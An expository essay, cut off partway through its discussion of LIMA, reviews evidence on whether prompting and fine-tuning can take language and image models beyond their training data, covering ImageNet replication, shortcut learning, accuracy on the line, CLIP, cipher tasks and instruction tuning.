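# How far prompting and fine-tuning can shape model behaviour beyond the training data

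## How supervised and generative models get their behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the network to predict a very large body of text, a stage known as pretraining. They then adapt the model to a purpose, such as answering questions or writing code, by giving it a written instruction or a few examples, or by training it further on a much smaller set of data. Steering means any deliberate change of this kind to a pretrained model's behaviour.

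Models steered by prompting or fine-tuning often behave sensibly in situations for which nobody wrote an example. Researchers disagree about how far this extends and why it happens. Supervised learning, an older kind of machine learning, is the best place to start because its link between data and behaviour is explicit.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, developers collect pairs of an input $x$ and the output $y$ they want for it. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) writes the resulting model as $P(y \mid x; \theta)$, the probability of each output given the input, with weights $\theta$. One of its examples is sentiment analysis, where the input is a sentence such as "I love this movie." and the output is one of five labels, from very positive to very negative.

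The weights start random, so the network at first spreads its probability roughly evenly over the five labels. A loss function measures how wrong it is on each training pair. The usual choice is $-\log P(y \mid x; \theta)$, which is zero when the correct label gets probability 1 and about 1.6 when it gets one fifth, and which grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, pair after pair, until the loss stops falling.

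A classifier with five fixed labels always outputs five probabilities, one for each label. It does so even when the input is a recipe or a question about who directed the film, and no rewording of the input will produce a sixth label.

The training data also determine where the classifier can be trusted. Suppose the developers trained it on film reviews, set aside another 1,000 at random, and found that it labels 90% of those correctly. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or just under one percentage point, so its accuracy on new film reviews very probably lies between 88% and 92%. This inference holds however the network works internally, provided the new reviews come from the same probability distribution as the old ones, the training distribution.

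Kettle reviews come from a different distribution, so testing the classifier on a thousand film reviews doesn't measure its accuracy on kettle reviews. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The classifier might still work, since "love" suggests a positive review in both cases, or it might lose accuracy. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that models in one benchmark of real-world shifts consistently lost accuracy.

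### Learning from text itself

Pretraining does away with the annotator. The network receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The token that actually comes next serves as the correct answer, so any text supplies its own labels. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}),$$

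and the loss is again the negative logarithm. To generate text, a program samples a token from the prediction, appends it, and repeats. A model at this stage, before any further training, is a base model.

A base model is technically still a classifier over a fixed vocabulary of tokens. But sequences of these tokens can spell any text, so the fixed vocabulary doesn't limit what the model can write.

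The single objective of predicting text also trains a model on many tasks at once. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by Anthropic researchers, gives the example of a document containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the rest well requires something like long multiplication, just as predicting the moves of varied chess games requires the rules of chess. The web also holds translations next to originals and answers below questions, so lowering the loss on all of this text requires some competence at each task.

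Sentiment classification can be treated as a special case of text prediction. The survey by Liu, Jiang and colleagues describes a template that turns the review "I love this movie." into "I love this movie. Overall, it was a ___ movie." A program compares the probabilities that the language model assigns to "excellent", "good", "OK", "bad" and "horrible" in the gap, then maps the most probable word to a label. The same model can translate a sentence, with no change to its weights, if the template puts "English:" before the sentence and "French:" after it. The user chooses the set of labels and can change it without retraining the model.

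If a generative model has low loss on held-out text, it will predict more text from the same source about equally well. But predicting text well can mean repeating errors, because where documents usually continue with a popular mistake, predicting that mistake gives low loss. People also rarely give a model a random page of its corpus, so the same-distribution assumption may not hold in use.

Until 2020, the usual practice was to pretrain a model and then train it again for each task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The turning point was GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained the model, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. They then specified each task in the input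 text, without changing the weights, using an instruction only (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% under those three conditions. The best earlier model fine-tuned for the task, which also had no access to reference documents, scored 60.5%. But on another question set, Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9% when given examples, below the fine-tuned model's 36.6%.

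Tasks that the team made up are better evidence of how far prompting can reach beyond the training data. In one, the model had to restore a word with a stray symbol between each letter and the next. GPT-3 succeeded 66.9% of the time with 100 examples in the input. With only an instruction, it could rarely do this or any of the related scrambling tasks, and no model in the series could restore a word spelled backwards. The team also defined a nonexistent word, "Gigamuru", as a Japanese musical instrument, and the model wrote a plausible sentence about playing one at home. Brown and colleagues thought it likely that the model learned such artificial tasks from the input, and that it learned translation during pretraining. They left open whether examples in general teach a task or help the model to recognise one from pretraining.

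### Ways of steering a pretrained model

Some methods of steering change the context, meaning the text that precedes the output, and others change the weights.

Instructions and worked examples in a prompt both change only the model's context. An instruction needs no data beyond the sentence that states it, while worked examples require a few input–output pairs. Adapting to a task in either way is called in-context learning. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as conditioning. With a prefix $s$, the model computes $P_\theta(x_n \mid s, x_{<n})$ instead of $P_\theta(x_n \mid x_{<n})$, and $\theta$ stays the same. Removing the prefix therefore restores the original behaviour. Prompting can still change behaviour a fair amount. Before special training for chat was routine, researchers turned a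 base model into a rough assistant by starting the input with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights by continuing training on prompts paired with the responses developers want, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. It is called instruction tuning when the pairs cover many tasks, each phrased as a request. Like the film-review classifier, SFT is supervised learning with a labelled set and a training distribution, but it starts from weights that already encode a great deal rather than from random ones.

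Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights without anyone writing the desired response. The model produces several responses to a prompt, something scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the responses, for instance by checking a final number against the known answer or by running code against tests. RLVR needs problems with checkable answers but not worked solutions.

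Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on any target text. Reinforcement learning uses responses sampled from the model, so it can't reinforce a response the model never samples. Much of the argument about new abilities depends on this difference.

Midtraining comes between pretraining and the stages just described, which together make up post-training. It changes the weights by training on documents in bulk. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that it has no agreed definition and traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) offer a workable definition, which is an intermediate phase that mixes general text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics or text in instruction format. In their experiments with a model of one billion weights, midtraining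 helped in the domain that its documents covered. A mix with 20% code cut the loss after later fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while a mathematics mix had no effect on it.

Researchers can also edit activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing text, without changing the prompt or the weights.

The training stages differ greatly in size. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the complete data for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, followed by SFT, DPO and RLVR. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Post-training could still add a lot, because a token count does not measure how much each token changes the weights.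 It also took about 9 of the 56 days that the Olmo team spent on its larger reasoning model, partly because they ran each stage several times to find good settings.

The Olmo recipe also deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning in its midtraining data. A "base model" in a recent paper may therefore have already seen many demonstrations of the behaviour that post-training appears to bring out.

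### Three meanings of "beyond the training data"

The phrase "beyond the training data" is ambiguous when a model has several training sets, and people on different sides of the argument often mean different things by it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an unusual model that helps to separate the meanings. The model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its first round of fine-tuning used instruction–response pairs drawn from period reference works such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. One example to consider with this model is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one five places further along the alphabet.

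If a user asks talkie in plain English to decode a message in this cipher, and none of the fine-tuning pairs dealt with ciphers, the request lies outside the fine-tuning set. The pretraining corpus still covers the topic, since shift ciphers date back to Julius Caesar and many old books explain them. Assistants constantly get requests like this because nobody can write a demonstration for every question a user may ask.

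A request to write the decoder as a Python function instead is also outside the pretraining corpus, because Python appeared in 1991. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on the old text a set of short programming problems, with other Python functions in the prompt as examples, and allowed 100 attempts per problem. When the prompt contained the function that encodes a message, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The correct solutions from the models trained on old text were all one-line programs or small edits of code in the prompt. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better.

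A user could also ask talkie to decode the message and reply with a recipe in rhyme. Ciphers, recipes and rhymes all occur in the corpus, but very probably not all three together, so the reply would be a new combination of familiar parts. How new it counts as depends on how finely one divides the parts, and the Python case shows that this is hard to settle. The decoder as a whole is outside the corpus, but it can also be described as a recombination of syntax from the prompt and the idea, from a corpus full of arithmetic, that subtraction undoes addition.

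### Why nobody can easily check the pretraining corpus

Fine-tuning sets are small enough to search, but outsiders cannot search the pretraining corpora of the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Genewein and colleagues run into this problem in their theory. They can prove results about tasks to which pretraining gave zero probability, but they concede that at the scale of leading models it is hard to tell which tasks are "substantially" novel, because the pretraining distribution is known only implicitly.

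Access to the training corpus does not fully settle whether a model has seen something before. The GPT-3 team searched its corpus for benchmark questions, treating any shared run of 13 words as a sign of a leak. A bug left some of the overlaps in place, and retraining would have cost too much, so the team compared scores with and without the suspect questions and found little difference on most benchmarks. But matching strings of words cannot catch a paraphrase. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) raises the underlying question of whether text is novel merely because the corpus does not contain it word for word.

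Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such matching misses. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", items worded differently from a test question but whose solution is enough to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces and for all of the simple Python exercises in MBPP. None of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

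Those headline shares may be too high or too low. A language model judged up to a hundred candidates per problem in each dataset, so even if it wrongly flagged only a few in every hundred, it would find a "duplicate" for almost any problem. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs for this reason. The shares could also be too low because the first model missed many of the looser matches and the search covered only the closest candidates.

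Their training experiment provides stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half with no duplicates in training. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for real corpora, scores on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. A model can thus do well on a question that is absent from its corpus in every form, largely because it trained on similar ones.

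Some researchers avoid the problem by building a corpus whose limits they know. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses simple machine-written stories with almost no spelling mistakes, so a typo is out-of-distribution for any model trained only on them. Others use only text from before a cutoff date, as with talkie. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *A Language Model from 1913*, which has about 7 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of older text and limited the responses in its fine-tuning data to the vocabulary of historical sources.

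Levine and colleagues describe models of this type as free of contamination by construction, but talkie can produce details about the Second World War and the United Nations, presumably because its training data included misdated documents or later editorial notes. Its later fine-tuning also used a modern Claude model as judge and another as conversation partner. None of this introduces much Python, so the programming test is probably still valid. Controlling the data this way also limits model size. These models are far weaker than the ones whose reach is in dispute, so their failures are weak evidence of what a larger model could do.

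There are four competing views of what steering a model, by prompting or fine-tuning, can achieve. On the first, behaviour stays bounded by the training data, so a model is dependable only near what its training covered, however fluent it sounds elsewhere. On the selection view, pretraining supplied the abilities and steering makes some of them reliable. On the character view, which Marks and colleagues defend, steering picks out a persona, a consistent pattern of behaviour like that of a character in a story, whose traits then govern what the model does in situations that no example covered. On the creation view, enough further training, especially reinforcement learning, can make a model produce behaviour that was previously out of its practical reach.

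## The view that behaviour stays bounded by the training data

The case for this view began with image classifiers, whose training sets researchers could inspect.

### Image classifiers on new photographs

For most of the 2010s, researchers ranked image classifiers by their accuracy on one fixed set of photographs from ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes such as goldfish and payphone. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the scores held for new photographs of the same kind. The team took candidates from a similar upload period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied much of the original collection. As in the original project, crowd workers looked at a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. The team then chose 10,000 images that workers had selected at rates similar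 to those for the original test images.

Every model lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new test set, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. Random sampling explains about one point of the drop. The newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning against the old test set had fitted the models to its particular pictures, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. They could also shift average accuracy by 14 points just by changing how strongly workers had to agree on an image for it to be included.

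*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the reported drop was partly a statistical artefact. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured shares were noisy. Most Flickr candidates were poorer examples of their class than ImageNet's own pictures, so a candidate with a high measured share was often a doubtful picture that had scored well by chance. Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 workers, who selected the original pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for the bias reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 (give or take 1.5). The classifiers were therefore less brittle than the original figure suggests, though they still lost a few points between two sets of pictures that researchers had carefully tried to make alike.

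### Shortcuts and underspecification

Much larger failures occur when the training set contains a misleading regularity. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on other data. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with this layout but could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned their locations. Nothing in the training images favoured shape over location, so more images of the same kind would not have helped.

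The same thing happens with real data. One classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training set but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that bigger datasets solve the problem, since a larger set of ordinary photographs still shows most cows on grass.

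The training data do not determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On the usual test they scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test did not predict its score on the pixelated one.

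D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified, because many different networks satisfy it equally well and ordinary testing doesn't distinguish them. They found the same thing after fine-tuning, which is more relevant to steering. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning, yet their accuracy varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to score how similar two sentences are. These copies did about equally well on the task but differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

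I think this is the best evidence from supervised learning for the view, because it shows that a model's training set and an excellent score on it don't determine how the model behaves on other inputs.

It is evidence that good behaviour is not guaranteed there, but it does not show that behaviour must be bad. Broader pretraining also helped. A larger network first trained on about 300 million other images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, with a spread of only 0.8 points between copies. On low-contrast pictures, though, its copies varied more than the ResNets did.

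### Accuracy on the line

If behaviour outside the training distribution were simply arbitrary, accuracy there would bear no relation to accuracy inside it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models and usually found a very tight relation. It becomes a straight line once both accuracies go through the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ runs this backwards, so an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where raw percentages bunch together. The relation is then

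$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ depend on the two datasets. Suppose $u = 1$ and $v = -0.4$. A model with 84% accuracy inside the distribution then gets about 73% outside it, a loss of 11 points, while a model with 97.7% gets 94.5% and loses only 3.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple account of how such a line could arise. Give each model a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and let the model be right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's average accuracy is

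$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit of this accuracy is a linear function of $s$ for any test set of this type, so the probit accuracies on two such sets are linear functions of each other. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Still, it shows that one would expect a line if the new images were harder but required the same skills.

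For 219 ImageNet models, the line explained 99.6% of the variance in probit accuracy on the new test set. On a smaller benchmark, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, or more data from the same source, moved a model along the line but not above it.

This result is evidence against the claim that test scores are worthless beyond the training distribution, since improving the score inside it usually improved accuracy outside it too. But it also partly supports the view that behaviour stays bounded by the training data. After years of new architectures and training methods, models still fell on a line relating the two accuracies, and the line's position depended on the data.

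The relation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on breast tissue images from hospitals in the training set scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models more accurate inside the distribution do worse outside it.

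The line predicts a model's average accuracy, but it is little help to a developer who cares about particular cases. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ResNets varied by only about 0.2 points. Yet two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 16% on the usual test. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a similar relation for how often fine-tuned language models give unsafe or sycophantic answers.

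### Image models trained on the web

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP scored above the line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. Users specify the classes in words, such as "a photo of a payphone", so they can steer CLIP by prompt, as they would a language model. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points on Recht and colleagues' new test set, where most ImageNet models lost 12. Researchers call the accuracy a model has beyond what the line predicts its effective robustness.

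CLIP seemed to show that a new kind of training could take a model beyond its data, perhaps because language had taught it more general concepts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They trained two models on the same 463,622 ImageNet images, one with the images' original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, and the other with class labels. The two models were about equally robust for their level of accuracy, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

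Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, using 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then turned it into a classifier by searching the captions for class names, without any language model. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP-style training. They also tried more than a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model, which changed its accuracy considerably but did not really improve its robustness. They concluded that the robustness came almost entirely from the greater diversity of the training images.

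This result strongly supports the view that training data limit behaviour, but it also implies that the limits are much wider for a model trained on web-scale data. Sketches and odd camera angles are out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet, while a web-scale collection contains plenty of both.

How well a model performs within the limits of its training data depends on how often each concept appears there. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five pretraining sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including CLIP models and image generators. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird species adds five points of accuracy, adding another five takes 10,000 pictures in total.

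Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do well on common concepts only because the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with a concept's frequency in the training data. They also built a test from 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and eggnog, on which CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models. Accuracy in these results follows a logarithmic curve, so it falls gradually as concepts become rarer, with no point at which ability stops.

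Multimodal chat models, which take both images and text, show a similar contrast. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 15 of them on 20 datasets in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*. Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, scored 81% on a set of 345 kinds of object drawn and photographed in several styles, where the best earlier specialised method had reached 65.5%. On the breast-tissue images it scored 48.5%, no better than guessing, while a specialised classifier scored 94.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the common-object domains were in the training data. They describe all the medical and molecular results as near-random, but that is too strong. Gemini scored 57% on a seven-way skin-lesion test where guessing gives 14%.

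Their diagnosis of the failures is less favourable to the bounded view. They trained a simple linear classifier on the visual features that open models had extracted, and it did far better than the prompted models. Much of the information needed to tell the medical images apart was already inside the network, but the prompt had not brought it out.

### Probable and improbable answers

The classic statement of this view for language models is *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). It argues that we should think of a chatbot solving a mathematics problem as a next-word predictor that someone is using to solve it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues therefore predicted that the chatbot's accuracy would depend on how common the task, the input and the correct answer are in web text, even when that should not matter.

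A shift cipher makes a clean test because each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so accuracy shouldn't depend on how likely the decoded sentence is. But if a network can't reliably decode some of the letters, it will fill them in based on what is common in ordinary text, and it will be right more often when the answer is ordinary. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

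Task frequency had a similar effect. A shift of 13 letters, commonly used to hide spoilers online, appears over 100 times more often in web text than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-letter version but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from the 12-letter version. It also correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

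These errors are fluent, and a reader without the key would have no reason to doubt the sentence about the apocalypse. They also fit the logarithmic curve for images better than they fit a hard boundary. GPT-4 correctly reversed more than half of the random word sequences, even though such sequences are very unlikely to be in any corpus.

McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis, reasoning that next-word prediction takes up far more of the training. That was a reasonable starting point in 2023, before developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning. The accuracy figures describe models that are now three years old and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

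### Reasoning under changed data

Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer (chain-of-thought reasoning). This might free them from relying on familiar answers, since each step could be easy even if the whole problem is new. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using models whose training data they controlled completely.

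Zhao and colleagues used an artificial language with strings of letters and two main operations. F1 is a shift cipher with a shift of 13, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Told to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. Models got 100% of the chains exactly right on combinations of operations from the training set. When they were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. They got none right when the test included an operation that was absent from training.

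When F2 followed by F2 was held out of training, the models always got the first step right but almost never reached the correct final answer. In the three training pairs, a first F2 was always followed by F1. A model could therefore fit the training data perfectly with the rule "after F2, apply F1", without learning to read the second instruction. This looks similar to the stars and moons example. With only two operations, the data could hardly rule out this shortcut, so it's unclear how far the result applies to models that have seen thousands of operations in many combinations.

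Another test showed that models can give correct answers with incorrect reasoning. When models trained only on F1 followed by F2 were asked for the reverse order, their answers were always right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but the intermediate steps they wrote were always wrong. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to make four.

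Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. Let $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ be the average loss on $n$ training examples, $R_{\text{test}}$ the expected loss on the test distribution, and $B$ the largest possible loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The distance $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. (The last term is strictly valid only if the model was chosen without looking at the $n$ examples, so for a trained model the first term should come from held-out data.)

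The inequality gives only an upper bound on the loss. If losses run from 0 to 1, the right-hand side exceeds 1 once $\Delta$ passes one half, and then every model satisfies the inequality, including a perfect one. Film reviews and kettle reviews barely overlap as texts, so a film-review classifier could be flawless or useless on kettle reviews without contradicting the theorem. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about older theorems of this type, which allow a wide range of outcomes even though the results of real models fall along a narrow line. The mathematics supports the claim that good performance isn't guaranteed far from the training data, but not the claim that models must fail there.

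### How tight the bound is

Zhao and colleagues also tested larger and pretrained models, which addresses the objection that the models in their reasoning study were small and trained only on strings of letters. They repeated the experiments with models of different designs, from 62,000 weights to 3 billion, and saw similar declines. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, on the same artificial tasks. Both had given random answers before fine-tuning, which suggests that the tasks were new to them, and both showed similar trends afterwards.

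The second reply is more relevant, but it addresses a narrower question than the objection raises. The test inputs were out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning set, which allowed the same shortcuts as before. So the experiment shows that narrow fine-tuning can leave a capable model with a narrow rule, which is a useful warning to anyone who steers models this way. It doesn't measure how far a large model that hasn't been trained on such a restricted task can go beyond its pretraining corpus.

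Zhao and colleagues concede that they can't measure this for leading models, because the training data are closed. They add that brittleness may be subtler in realistic settings. Both points are fair, but together they make the view hard to test. If a model succeeds, defenders of the view can say that the training data must have contained something similar, and if it fails, that the data contained nothing similar. The duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's corpus show that the first claim is often justified. But to explain a model's success or failure, the view needs a measure of how far the task is from the training data that doesn't depend on the result. Fang and colleagues had such a measure because they controlled the images, and Udandarao and colleagues had one because they could count concepts. Nobody outside the companies has one for the leading chat models.

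The breadth of modern corpora also makes it unclear what "near the training data" means. If it means close to particular training examples, the view is a substantial claim, but it is false as a general limit on current models, because AI systems have proved long-open mathematical conjectures whose proofs were in no corpus. It could instead mean reachable by recombining ideas and methods in the corpus. A defender can then count the new proofs as recombinations, but almost anything is reachable from a corpus that covers most of published mathematics and a large part of the web, so on this reading the view predicts little.

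Neither problem rules out a more modest version of the view, in which models become less reliable as tasks and answers become rarer in the training data, and a high score on familiar cases doesn't show which rule a model has learned. There is good evidence for this version in image models and in the language models of 2023. Developers have reason to assume it still holds to some degree until measurements show otherwise.

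Even the modest version does not fully explain one of Zhao and colleagues' results. When they added examples of the missing combinations to the fine-tuning data, at a rate of about 15 in every 100,000, accuracy on those combinations quickly recovered. They take this as further evidence that models depend on having seen similar patterns, but so few examples can hardly have taught the operations from scratch. More likely, the network could already carry out each step, and the examples only corrected the rule for when to use it.

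## The view that steering selects from what pretraining supplied

If a few examples can correct the rule for when a network uses an ability, a modest fine-tuning set might do the same for many abilities at once. Experiments from 2021 and 2022 suggested this was possible, because training on some tasks improved performance on tasks not in the fine-tuning data.

### Instruction tuning and unseen tasks

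In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion weights on them. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and, to test the model on one cluster, fine-tuned a copy on the others. For the copy they tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also left out paraphrasing, because it is a similar task. The fine-tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt.

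GPT-3 was a different model, though, so comparisons with FLAN's own base model are more informative. Fine-tuning helped on most datasets, but on only three of seven tasks that consisted of finishing a sentence or paragraph. That makes sense if the tuning mostly taught the model to treat an instruction as a request, since a base model already completes text. Copies trained without written instructions did much worse on unseen tasks.

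Fine-tuning also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suspect that learning the training tasks took up all of a small model's capacity. It's also possible that pretraining gave the small models too little for fine-tuning to select from.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, got a similar result with a model of 11 billion weights. It matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets covering four types of task held out of fine-tuning. They suspected that much of a language model's ability to do new tasks comes from web pages such as trivia lists, which are in effect labelled examples. They checked that their test data had not leaked into the pretraining corpus, but that corpus could still have included similar tasks.

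OpenAI's InstructGPT extended this from research datasets to requests from real users. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and then applied RLHF, using less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining. Almost all the data was in English, yet when someone asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote one. GPT-3 had answered the same request with three more writing assignments in fluent French. The base model could therefore already write French, and fine-tuning changed how it responded to a request.

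This evidence is limited. The team chose the prompts to illustrate the effect and didn't measure how often it occurred. InstructGPT also often replied in English to requests in other languages. All three models are long obsolete, but researchers still dispute the explanation proposed for their behaviour.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named that explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Alignment here means training a model to respond as its users want. The hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people, out of the many it has seen.

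If steering selects from what pretraining supplied, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from online sources, mainly how-to articles and highly rated answers on question-and-answer sites, and wrote 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant. The other 50 came from an existing instruction dataset.

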